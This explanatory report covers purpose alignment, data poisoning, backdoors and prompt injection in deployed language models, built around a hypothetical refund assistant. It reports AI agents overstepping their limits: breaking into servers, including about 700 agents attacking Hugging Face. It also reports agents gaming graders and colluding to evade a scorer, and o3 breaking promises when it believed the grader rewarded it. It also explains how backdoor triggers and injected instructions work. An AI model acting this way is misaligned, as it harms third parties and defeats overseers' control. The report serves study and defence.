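# Purpose alignment and training-data manipulation as security risks in large language models

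## What purpose alignment and data poisoning mean

A large language model is a computer program that generates text piece by piece, following statistical patterns it learned from a very large body of writing. Companies use these models as customer-service assistants, coding tools and agents. An agent is a language model that acts through other software, such as by running commands, sending messages or changing records. An organisation that relies on a language model faces two connected security risks. The model may do things outside the job the organisation gave it, which is a failure of purpose alignment. Someone may also have tampered with the data the model learned from, which is data poisoning.

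### How developers build a model and deployers use it

Training happens in stages, and different people supply the data at each. The account in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote, starts with the collection and cleaning of text from across the internet. Pretraining follows. The model processes billions or trillions of examples and learns to predict the next token, a word or fragment of a word. For a text with tokens x₁ … xₙ, training adjusts the model's weights θ (the numbers that set the strength of connections inside the network) so as to reduce

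−Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

a sum that shrinks as the model assigns higher probability to each token that actually comes next. The formula has no term for who wrote the text. An attacker's web page moves the weights by the same rule as an encyclopaedia article, and that is why poisoning is possible at all.

Pretraining yields a base model that continues text well but follows instructions poorly, and post-training turns it into an assistant. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, illustrates the usual order with InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. Developers first fine-tune the base model on a small set of ideal answers. People then compare alternative answers, and developers train a separate reward model to predict which one people would prefer.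 In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. (For mathematics and code, an automatic check of the answer can supply the reward.) So a person who writes ideal answers or votes in the comparisons can shape the model without publishing anything on the web.

The developer trains the model and the deployer uses it in a product or organisation, though a deployer that fine-tunes a downloaded model does some of the training too. The deployer also builds a system around the model. It writes a system prompt, which is text placed before the user's messages to describe the model's job, and it connects the model to other software through tools. To use a tool, the model outputs a request, such as a query to a billing database. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input for the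 next step. Permissions in that software determine the system's authority, meaning what the deployer technically permits the model to read, change or trigger. The deployer can write the same limits into the prompt, but that only makes a forbidden action less likely, whereas the permissions block it.

### The refund assistant

A hypothetical company sells accounting software to small businesses by subscription, with invoices of up to $5,000. It downloads a freely available model, fine-tunes it on its support tickets and deploys it as an assistant on its website. The assistant's written purpose is to answer billing questions from the company's customers and refund mistaken charges of up to $100 per invoice, while staff handle everything else.

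| What shapes the assistant | Who can write to it | When it takes effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Downloaded model weights | The original developer; anyone who can alter the copy the company downloads; at one remove, authors of web pages in the pretraining data | Before the company's own training |
| Three years of support tickets with staff replies | Customers, support staff, an outside contractor who cleans the files | Fine-tuning, which the company repeats every three months |
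| Ratings of draft replies | Support staff, customers who click a rating button | Preference training |
| Customer messages, help articles, notes on accounts | Customers and staff | During each conversation |

The assistant can look up an invoice, search the help articles, issue a refund and send an email. Two of these tools can do more than the assistant's purpose requires. The payment service behind the refund tool accepts any amount up to the full invoice, so the $100 limit exists only in the system prompt. The invoice tool, an off-the-shelf connector, can also change the bank account that receives a refund.

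The most likely attacker is a customer who wants a bigger refund. A fraud ring might file tickets for months to try to influence the next round of fine-tuning, or bribe someone at the contractor. A stranger might upload a doctored copy of the model under a familiar name. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts such attackers by their access: control of training data, direct access to the weights, distribution of adapters (small add-on files that modify a model), or use of a commercial fine-tuning service through its interface. Filing tickets and bribing the contractor's staff are attacks on the training data, while making a doctored copy requires access to the weights. The company trains on its own machines and uses no adapters, so nobody can attack it through adapters or a fine-tuning service.

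### Purpose alignment and its neighbours

A model's intended purpose consists of the tasks, users, data and actions that its deployer has specified for it in writing. Purpose alignment is the degree to which the model's actual behaviour stays within that purpose. It is not an established term. The closest earlier wording is in *Of Models and Tin Men* (Phelps and Ranson, 2023), which described the key problem of AI safety as alignment "between the intended purpose and the actual behavior". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides the work into defining the system's purpose, building the system, and verifying that it meets the specification. On either account, someone has to write the purpose down first, because departures from it cannot be measured otherwise.

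*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) introduced a narrower idea, operational safety, which is the ability of a model with a specific purpose to accept queries within that purpose and refuse all others. The definition includes acceptance because an assistant that refused everything would never stray but would be useless. The paper's benchmark scores models on both abilities and is one way to test whether a model keeps to its purpose. However, operational safety only covers whether the model accepts or refuses each query. If a customer asks the refund assistant a proper billing question, and the assistant answers it properly but also issues a $400 refund, the model was right to accept the query and strayed from its purpose only in issuing the refund. Purpose alignment has to cover actions and data as well as topics.

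Excessive agency, by contrast, is a fault in what the deployer has given the model. The term comes from OWASP, an open community that publishes security guidance. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* traces the fault to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy, and the refund assistant has all three. Its invoice tool can change bank details, its payment service accepts refunds above the limit, and no person approves a large refund before it goes out. The vulnerability exists regardless of what makes the model malfunction, such as a bad prompt or an attacker, so an assistant can have excessive agency without ever misbehaving. A chatbot can also stray far from its purpose when it has no tools and almost no agency.

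A system can be aligned with its purpose even if that purpose is bad. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) separates direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals whatever the effect on others, from social alignment, which takes into account everyone the system affects. Purpose alignment is close to direct alignment. An assistant built to talk customers out of refunds they are legally entitled to would score very well on it. The same assistant would depart from its purpose if it helped a customer's child with algebra, even if the help was kind and correct. Testing for purpose alignment also does not answer the harder questions in the broader literature about what a machine should serve. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), for example, warns that following expressed intentions may be inadequate in some situations.

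An assistant's purpose can also include conflicting goals. Phelps and Ranson ran 960 trials in which GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 acted as a shopping assistant for both a customer and a corporation with opposed preferences. In one condition, the customer wanted an electric car and the prompt described the assistant as deeply committed to Shell Oil's profits. The assistant sometimes chose against the customer, and how often it did so depended partly on who would see its explanation. Neither choice is clearly a departure from the assistant's purpose, because the prompt called for loyalty to both parties without ranking them. The refund assistant could face the same conflict if its instructions were to keep customers happy and also enforce the $100 limit.

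### Data poisoning, backdoors and how to count success

Data poisoning is the deliberate manipulation of training data, at any stage of training, to change what the trained model does. Vassilev and colleagues describe attackers buying expired or available web domains that a published dataset still links to and replacing the content. The human contributions used in fine-tuning and preference training, they add, can be manipulated in the same way. They use the term "model poisoning" for attacks in which someone supplies a maliciously built model. The doctored download in the refund case is model poisoning, although the customer could not have distinguished it from data poisoning.

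Data poisoning is deliberate, but training data can also damage purpose alignment by accident. Suppose the company's support staff had a habit of exceeding the limit whenever a customer was angry. The tickets record that habit, so an assistant fine-tuned on them learns to give angry customers too much money. This damages purpose alignment just as an attack would, and a customer who discovers the pattern can exploit it just as well.

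Some poisoning degrades a model's overall performance or skews its answers on one subject. A backdoor is more selective: a planted behaviour that appears only when a particular condition, the trigger, is met. What the model then does is the payload. For the refund assistant, the payload might be a full-invoice refund and the trigger some feature of the customer's message that ordinary customers never produce. Li and colleagues found that researchers have moved well beyond password-like triggers to long text templates, themes, cues that cross languages and even numerical patterns in a model's internal representation of its input. They recommend thinking of a trigger as a class of conditions. A defence that searches for one odd string will miss a trigger that consists of a topic.

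Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered tests in which the payload appears. This rate means little without the number of attempts each test allows. If a trigger works 5 per cent of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker with 20 tries succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. A fair test also includes the same requests without the trigger, because if the payload is an overpayment, an assistant that overpays everybody would have an attack success rate of 100 per cent even without a backdoor.

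### Poisoning is not prompt injection

Prompt injection causes a model, or the application around it, to treat an attacker's content as instructions. The attacker may type that content directly or leave it in a web page, email or document that the system will later read (indirect prompt injection). Vassilev and colleagues attribute the weakness to instructions and data reaching a language model through the same channel. Prompt injection does not change the model's weights, so the attack ends once the attacker's text is removed from everything the system reads, including its stored memory. Poisoning changes what the model learns, and therefore its weights. The effect is present in every copy of the model and remains after the document that caused it is deleted, so the remedy is to retrain or repair the model.

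Other sources use "data poisoning" more loosely than this. The definition in OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* includes manipulating embedding data, the numerical form in which a system stores documents for later search. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) points out that "poisoning" alone is too vague, since an attacker may poison pretraining data, a searchable document store, a tool description or the model's stored memory. Planting a document in a search store doesn't change the model's weights, so for a defender it belongs with indirect prompt injection, even if it is called poisoning.

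The same text can be used for both prompt injection and data poisoning. For example, a customer of the invented company writes a ticket containing instructions to the assistant. When the assistant reads the ticket, that is prompt injection. Three months later, the company adds the ticket and any reply it received to the fine-tuning set. If the attacker counted on that, it is also data poisoning, and blocking the customer's account in the meantime doesn't keep the ticket out of the training data.

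### How the two risks connect

A backdoor is a departure from purpose that an attacker can trigger on demand. Other departures occur in ordinary use, so a deployer who samples enough conversations has a fair chance of finding them. Sampling is unlikely to expose a well-made backdoor, because its trigger doesn't come up in ordinary use. If the trigger appears in none of a deployer's 10,000 test conversations, the tests will show an assistant that keeps to its purpose, which will be correct for the inputs tested but won't rule out a backdoor.

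The amount of harm depends on what the model can do and what the deployer lets it do. With the same poison, a successful trigger yields at most $100 per invoice if the payment service enforces the $100 limit. If the limit is only in the system prompt, the trigger yields up to $5,000, which the bank-details function could then send to an account the attacker chooses. Capabilities the company doesn't need can also increase the harm. The company needs a model that understands invoices, but the one it downloaded can also write persuasive prose, which together with the email tool is enough to phish the company's own customers. Casper and colleagues observe that tasks very often do not need state-of-the-art intelligence, and they treat limits on a system's autonomy, generality and intelligence as separate safety measures.

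OWASP's 2026 list of the ten most critical risks for language-model applications ranks excessive agency third and data and model poisoning fifth, according to SC World's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. In the announcement from OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says that expert judgment and the record of real incidents agree most clearly on excessive agency. Bargury's company has an interest in the subject, but the refund arithmetic also supports concern about excessive agency, since a deployer who cannot rule out poisoning can still cap the losses from it.

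Security engineers usually sort harm under three headings: confidentiality (no unauthorised disclosure), integrity (data and behaviour stay correct) and availability (the service keeps working). OWASP classes data poisoning as an attack on integrity. That is accurate for the model, whose learned behaviour is no longer what the developer intended, but the damage can fall under any of the three headings. An oversized refund corrupts the company's accounts, whether a trigger or a customer's appeal to sympathy caused it. If the invoice tool can open every customer's records, either cause could also lead to a leak. A backdoor that made the assistant refuse all billing questions on the last day of each month would reduce availability, and staff could easily mistake it for an outage.

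## How a gap between purpose and behaviour becomes a security breach

Many departures from purpose at most embarrass the deployer. When the refund assistant helps a child with algebra, for example, no money or data moves. A departure becomes a security breach when an unneeded skill, an inappropriate permission or a habit from training leads the model to something the organisation has to protect. The developer controls the model's skills and what training rewards, while the deployer controls its permissions.

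### Surplus capability

Developers train one general model and sell it for thousands of jobs, so every deployment includes skills that the job doesn't use. Those skills tend to surface when the usual way of finishing an ordinary task is blocked. The model then tries other ways to finish it, which may include breaking into a computer if the model is able to.

OpenAI's technical report on its July 2026 security incident describes two such cases from training runs. In May, OpenAI accidentally gave an agent an impossible task: completing a spreadsheet using files on the internet, which it could not reach. The agent reasoned at length about workarounds, then tried and failed to break into an internal software server to get online. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a test social-media site, but the site's interface had no way to set the time. The agent took full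 control of the machine it was running on, changed its clock and received a reward for it. Neither task required knowledge of intrusion, and a model without that knowledge could only have reported the problem or made something up.

A blocked task isn't necessary, though. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Secondary Risks of Large Language Models*, studied harmless requests that a model fulfils while also doing something harmful. In one of their examples, a user asks how to free up disk space, and the assistant answers correctly and then recommends risky deletion commands. They explain this through the quantity that post-training roughly maximises:

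E[R_task + λR_help − μR_safe] − β KL(π‖π₀).

π is the trained model and π₀ is the model before this stage. R_task scores whether the answer completes the task, R_help rewards thoroughness, and R_safe is an imperfect estimate of harm. The last term penalises the model for moving far from π₀, and λ, μ and β are the weights.

Suppose two answers do the job equally well, but one includes a harmful extra. Under this objective, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of the harmful answer against the other by exp(ΔR/β), where ΔR is the harmful answer's total reward minus the other's. If raters like the extra detail and the harm estimate misses the problem, ΔR is positive and training raises the odds of the harmful answer. Chen and colleagues prove only that its probability stays above zero, which is a weak result and less informative than the odds, because the objective leaves some probability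 on anything the starting model could have said. If the starting model had no chance of producing the harmful extra, no reward could raise that chance, so the model must already have the surplus skill before this training.

### Surplus authority and the confused deputy

Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when it uses its own permissions on behalf of someone who doesn't have them. In the textbook example, a compiler, which turns source code into runnable software, has permission to write to its operator's billing file. A user without that permission names the billing file as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrites the bills. Every check passes because the user is allowed to run the compiler and the compiler is allowed to write to the file.

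A language model is an especially easy deputy to trick, because it receives requests and data as the same stream of text. A customer of the accounting company can't change the bank account that receives a refund, but the assistant can. If the customer persuades the assistant to change the account, the payment service receives a valid request from an authorised program and accepts it.

An AI tool was in this position when thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, in late October 2026. KBC's *AI could increase cyber-heists, experts warn* cites blockchain analysts who found that most of the money moved within about 20 minutes. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to Asianet Newsable's *Binance Co-Founder CZ Warns AI Is Making Hacking Easier*. Early coverage, such as The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous',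 analysts warn* (2026), found no evidence that AI had played a part, but it appeared before Binance published its initial findings on 3 November.

UA.News' *Expert says Binance’s internal AI was used in hack* gives a later account of the hack, drawing on The Jerusalem Post's interview with Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore. The attack began in June, when the thieves used a fake job interview and software hidden in an advertisement to take control of two engineers' computers. On 20 October, Segal says, the attacker used one of Binance's own AI tools to get into two more computers. The thieves later made the withdrawals through another employee's computer.

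Segal argues that the AI tool was the new element and that the rest of the attack did not need a language model. The rest included a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and overly broad deployment permissions, which supports Segal's point. The broad permissions were also a case of surplus authority, as was the final step of the theft. Goncalo Magalhaes of the security firm Immunefi told The National that no keys had leaked and that the company's own systems signed the withdrawals. The signing software was therefore a confused deputy, even if it contained no AI.

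UA.News doesn't report how the attacker misused the AI tool, so it's unclear whether a more resistant model would have helped. If the attacker misled the model with planted text, such a model might have refused. If the attacker gave it instructions through an engineer's stolen login, even a perfectly behaved model would probably have complied, because the instructions would have looked legitimate. Narrower permissions would have blocked the tool's part in the attack in either case. They might not have prevented the theft, since the attacker already controlled two machines and could have looked for another way to reach the others.

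### A wrongly learned objective

Reinforcement learning rewards a score that is only a stand-in for what the developer wants. If a coding score depends on passing a set of tests, a model can raise it by writing correct code or by tampering with the tests. If nobody notices the tampering, training reinforces it too. Researchers call this reward hacking. The refund assistant could learn a version of it from its rating button, since a customer who has just received $400 too much is likely to click "helpful".

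A gap between purpose and behaviour becomes a security breach when a model pursues a higher score by using a computer it is not authorised to use. In a July 2026 breach, the computer belonged to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking exercises: GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model trained to be highly persistent. The research model did most of what followed. Each exercise gave an agent a program with a specified flaw, and the agent had to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, using only that flaw. OpenAI intended to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, and it had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full ability.

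Many of the exercises were probably impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of them (22 per cent), according to OpenAI, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other.

They held those discussions on an improvised message board. The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents joined an attack on Hugging Face.

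The agents had already worked out how to compute the flags without solving the exercises. But they concluded from the benchmark's published description that an automated scorer would read their records and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI had not implemented this check. The agents spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer, and that search led hundreds of them to attack an outside company, largely to get past the check.

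METR examined the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer, such as its source code, 89 mentioned finding solutions or other agents' records, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. METR judged that about 60 mainly wanted to understand the scorer and about 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or records. OpenAI's report instead describes agents trying to cheat by finding the answers. METR's account is only slightly better supported, because the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do much of the reading and had no time to check its classifications in detail. They also thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

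Unclear instructions don't explain the attack. METR found that many agents acknowledged it was out of scope. One wrote that "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". At least one agent refused to take part, but such hesitation very rarely changed what the agents did.

Misbehaviour also seems to have spread from agent to agent. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in, most of them soon after one agent posted a method that worked. Of 100 joiners, a quarter cited an assignment from another agent or a division of labour. This doesn't prove that the behaviour spread, because the agents were copies of two models, many had similar impossible tasks, and some might have done the same alone. But they could not have shared stolen credentials or divided the work without the board.

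By OpenAI's account, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to a computing cluster and downloaded four private code repositories. On 19 July, agents also took control of parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI had received warnings. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym run and decided they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July, they took an internal server offline after finding that agents had taken it over, but the tests resumed two days later. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't connect it to its own agents until 20 July.

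OpenAI traces the behaviour to training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the stored original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI reviewed the models' reasoning and reports that such cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. This explanation is plausible but rests on OpenAI's evidence alone, because METR's agreement with the company excluded the question of how the behaviour arose. OpenAI also calls the incident an outlier that needed impossible tasks, long running times and messages between agents. It reports that its production prompts and software make such intrusions far rarer.

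On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack, alleging that the company had created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports the state's allegation that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta wants a court to order changes to the company's practices, take away any profits from the alleged misconduct and impose civil penalties. He also calls the attack one of 80 known incidents. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that these are cases in which OpenAI reported losing control of agents during testing, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

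OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The reply has some merit, since METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. But a problem the whole industry knows about is easier to foresee, and the June alert further supports the state's allegation. No court has ruled on the allegation.

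### Testing whether a model serves its grader

The incident doesn't show whether reinforcement learning teaches models in general to do what their graders reward. Ordinary tests can't settle this, because a model that tries to do what its users want behaves the same as one that tries to satisfy its grader whenever the grader rewards what users want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues distinguished the two by changing what a model had learned about its grader (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026).

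The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers a feature f (double quotation marks in code, say) and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse the preferences. None of the documents describe how a model behaves, so the copies could not simply imitate them. The researchers then gave both copies the same tasks and measured

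R(G_f, D_¬f) − R(G_¬f, D_f),

where R is the share of answers with feature f, and the brackets show what the grader G and the other party D prefer. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. For most comparisons they converted the rates to log-odds, so that features with different starting rates could be averaged.

Across 14 coding evaluations, the model sided with the grader more as training went on, while its choices between two other parties changed little. In the most troubling test, which concerned honesty, the model could finish its task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

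| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version had broken its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it saw any invented documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. Its behaviour changed because it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, which means that good conduct in a test may depend on what the model has learned about how the test is scored.

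To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an openly available model, to please a known party, and on short programming tasks the method identified the right party each time. A version trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The results for o3 come from coding tasks and from versions that OpenAI never released, so they show what this kind of training can produce, but not how often it occurs in any product. The results also matter for data poisoning, because if invented documents can change what a model treats as rewarded, an attacker who can write to the training data might be able to do the same.

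### Does it count as security if nobody attacks?

*LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of threats to agents, lists poor decisions and misaligned values alongside prompt injection and backdoors. It rejects the stricter view that security engineers defend only against adversaries, and that a model that misbehaves by itself has a safety or quality problem that belongs to a different team. But a broad definition of "security" doesn't show that the same people or methods should deal with all these problems.

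A system's owner suffers the same losses whether or not a criminal caused them. Chen and colleagues mention a coding tool from the company Replit that deleted a database while helping users modify code. The data is just as unavailable as if a criminal had deleted it. The distinction was no use to Hugging Face when it faced stolen credentials and copied private code. It had to shut the intruders out before anyone had told it that they were another company's test agents.

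An attacker can also provoke a departure from purpose that already exists. Chen and colleagues built an automated search for natural, harmless-looking prompts that cause a model to overreach. GPT-4o added harmful material to its answers 18.1 per cent of the time with a random baseline and 67.5 per cent of the time with the search. Prompts found using GPT-4o also worked on a Llama model about 46 per cent of the time. These models are now old, but the gap between the two GPT-4o figures illustrates the general problem that a failure rate in ordinary use can badly understate the rate an attacker can achieve by searching for such prompts.

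Suppose the refund assistant has learned from its tickets to overpay angry customers, and does so in 30 per cent of angry complaints. If 1 per cent of conversations are angry complaints, overpayments affect 0.3 per cent of conversations, which a quality team might tolerate. A fraudster who notices the pattern will complain angrily every time and be overpaid in 30 per cent of conversations, a hundred times the overall rate. Similarly, someone who knows that a persistent agent starts probing its surroundings when a task is impossible could deliberately give it such a task.

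The objection does hold for departures that reach nothing of value. If every off-topic poem were reported as a security incident, the security team would soon start ignoring the reports. The objection also holds for how to judge a repair. Cutting an accidental failure from 1 per cent of conversations to 0.1 per cent removes about nine-tenths of the accidental loss, if each case causes the same loss, but it may barely hinder an attacker who can find the remaining cases. A deployer therefore needs both kinds of work, and can treat a failure as a security matter if the model used a permission, or reached data, that the deployer would have refused to a stranger. That includes the $400 refund but not the algebra lesson.

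## Stating the purpose and testing the model against it

The refund assistant's one-sentence purpose, with its limit of $100 per invoice, is too loose to test against, because two careful testers could grade the same conversation differently. Suppose the company has charged a customer $180 by mistake. One tester might expect the assistant to refund $100, while the other expects it to pass the whole case to staff. They could also disagree about three $40 refunds on one invoice, each below the limit but $120 together. If the company decides such cases only after seeing what the assistant did, it will tend to decide them in the assistant's favour.

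### A statement that testers can check

A usable purpose statement specifies which tasks the assistant performs, which it refuses, what data it may read, what actions it may take and whose instructions it follows. It should be specific enough that a tester can read the record of a conversation and decide whether the assistant complied at each entry. For the refund assistant, the statement could look like this.

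| Part | Statement | Example of a test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permitted tasks | Explain invoices, charges and payment dates. Refund a mistaken charge, meaning a duplicate charge, a charge after cancellation or a price above the customer's plan. | A customer asks why March cost more than February. The assistant must answer. |
| Refused tasks | Everything else, including tax advice. Pass other billing disputes to staff. | A customer asks whether a laptop is tax-deductible. |
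| Data | The logged-in customer's own invoices and account notes, and the help articles. | A customer quotes another firm's invoice number. |
| Actions | Refund at most $100 in total per invoice, to the original payment method. If the mistake is larger, refund nothing and pass the case to staff. Email only the address on the account. Never change bank details. | A customer makes three separate requests for $40 on one invoice. The third must go to staff. |
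| Instructions | The company sets the rules. The logged-in customer may make requests within them. Text in tickets, notes and articles is information only. | An account note tells the assistant to ignore the limit. |

The definition of a mistaken charge leaves out some deserving customers, such as one whose promised discount never appeared on the invoice. The assistant has to send that customer to staff, which takes up staff time. The extra time is probably justified for entries that move money or expose records. The company can be less strict about what the assistant discusses.

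Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, proposes testing whether a feature gives advice outside its declared scope, even when that advice is correct. Zhou's example is an assistant on a clinical research platform that should only answer questions about configuration and documentation. If it recommends a treatment, it may breach regulatory limits even if the recommendation is good. Zhou also lists instability as a risk, because a new model version, an edited prompt or updated documents can change an assistant's behaviour while the surrounding software stays the same. The accounting company fine-tunes its model every three months, so it needs to repeat its tests at least that often.

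*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a format that a deployer can copy for individual tests. Its "authorization contract" consists of the user's instruction, the criteria for completing it and the actions that would exceed it. In a test of the refund assistant, the instruction might be a customer's complaint about being charged $60 twice. The assistant completes the task by refunding $60. It exceeds its authorisation if it refunds more, opens another customer's invoice or changes the bank details. The tester scores completion and authorisation separately, so an assistant that makes the right refund but also changes the bank details passes on completion and fails on authorisation.

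### Intended purpose in EU law

Article 3(12) of the EU AI Act defines intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". This includes the specific context and conditions of use that the provider describes in its instructions, technical documentation, and promotional or sales material. If the accounting company's website promised an assistant that resolves any billing problem, that promise would be evidence of a wider purpose than the one stated in the table above.

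Under the Act, a provider is anyone who develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under their own name. The accounting company does this with its assistant, so it would probably be both provider and deployer if it served customers in the EU.

The company's duties depend mainly on how it uses the AI system. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment and judging individuals' creditworthiness, but not refunding subscription charges. The company's most obvious duty is to make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is already clear from context. Under the Act's original timetable, that duty began on 2 August 2026.

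Providers of high-risk systems must assess the risks of the intended purpose and of reasonably foreseeable misuse, and deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use. The original timetable set the same August date for the listed uses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to as late as December 2027, so a company with a listed use should check the current consolidated text. A change of purpose can also put a system on the list. Before the accounting company used its assistant to judge whether sole traders were creditworthy, it would need to rewrite the statement of purpose and reassess its legal duties.

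### Judging the whole course of action and each step

An agent can pursue the right task and still take a step that the task doesn't justify. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, therefore define two separate tests. Let o₀ be the objective of the user's request, Tr the record of the agent's actions and their results so far, and a the next action. Then

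H_Tr(Tr, o₀) = 1 if the whole course of action serves the objective, and 0 otherwise;

H_a(a, Tr, o₀) = 1 if this particular action serves it, and 0 otherwise.

In the running example, a user asks a cooking assistant to suggest recipes. The assistant searches a recipe database and then checks the user's medical records for dietary restrictions. It has permission to read both. The course of action is still about recipes, so H_Tr is 1, but H_a is 0 for reading the medical records. In another example, the whole course of action goes wrong when the user asks the assistant to order ingredients and it starts shopping for a frying pan because the recipe recommends a particular brand.

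Siu and colleagues define H_a as 1 when an action contributes to the objective. Looking up medical records could meet that definition, since knowing about an allergy contributes to a good recipe. They reject the lookup because the task doesn't require it, which is a stricter standard. The choice of standard also matters for the refund assistant. Reading three years of a customer's invoices might help it understand a disputed charge, but it rarely needs more than one or two. Least privilege favours the stricter standard, at least for sensitive data, and the written statement should specify which one applies.

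The framework adds two further conditions. Source authorisation concerns whose instructions caused an action, and data isolation concerns whether information may pass from its source to its destination. In slightly simplified form, an action is secure only if

o₀ is allowed ∧ H_Tr = 1 ∧ H_a = 1 ∧ (the source is authenticated ∨ H_a = 1) ∧ the data flow is permitted.

The bracketed condition is meant to let an agent follow a recipe from a website whose author has no authority over it. But the formula already requires H_a = 1, so the bracket is always true and the source condition never rules anything out. In one of the paper's examples, text on a recipe site tells the assistant to pay with a particular card. Siu and colleagues call this a violation of source authorisation even though paying serves the task, but their formula would allow it.

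A deployer can fix this by specifying which details may come from outside text. For example, a recipe may supply the oven temperature but not the payment card. The statement for the refund assistant likewise sets the payment method and the email address, so a note on the account can't change either.

Checking one action at a time also misses harmful combinations, as Siu and colleagues acknowledge. An agent might copy a sensitive file into a shared folder and later open that folder to everyone, and each step would look reasonable by itself. The three $40 refunds are another example, and the tester needs a running total to catch them. Some leaks appear only across sessions, so testers who clear the assistant's memory after every test will never see it repeat one customer's balance to the next customer.

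The two tests are ideals, which Siu and colleagues call oracle functions. In practice, another language model often has to make the judgement. Siu and colleagues' framework covers attacks on deployed agents but not manipulation of training data.

### Refusing work outside the purpose

OffTopicEval, the benchmark from Lei and colleagues, tests the first two rows of such a statement. The researchers wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler. Each prompt gave a role, permitted and forbidden behaviour, and a standard reply for anything else. Each assistant received 50 legitimate questions, 3,351 plainly off-topic exam questions, and versions of the exam questions that another model had rewritten to look like part of the assistant's job. A chemistry question might become a query about an item on an invoice.

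The combined score is the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate A and the refusal rate R,

2AR / (A + R),

where R averages the refusal rates for plain and disguised questions. These are some of the results in English.

| Model | Accepted legitimate questions | Refused plain off-topic questions | Refused disguised questions | Combined score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 53.9 |
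| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% | 77.8 |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 80.0 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97.5 |

These models are old, so their scores are a poor guide to current products, but they show a lasting problem with combined scores, which can hide a low rate of either acceptance or refusal. Mistral scored higher than Qwen although it turned away more than a quarter of legitimate questions. For the accounting company, such an assistant would be worse than one that occasionally answered a chemistry question. The company should set separate minimum rates for accepting legitimate questions and refusing off-topic ones.

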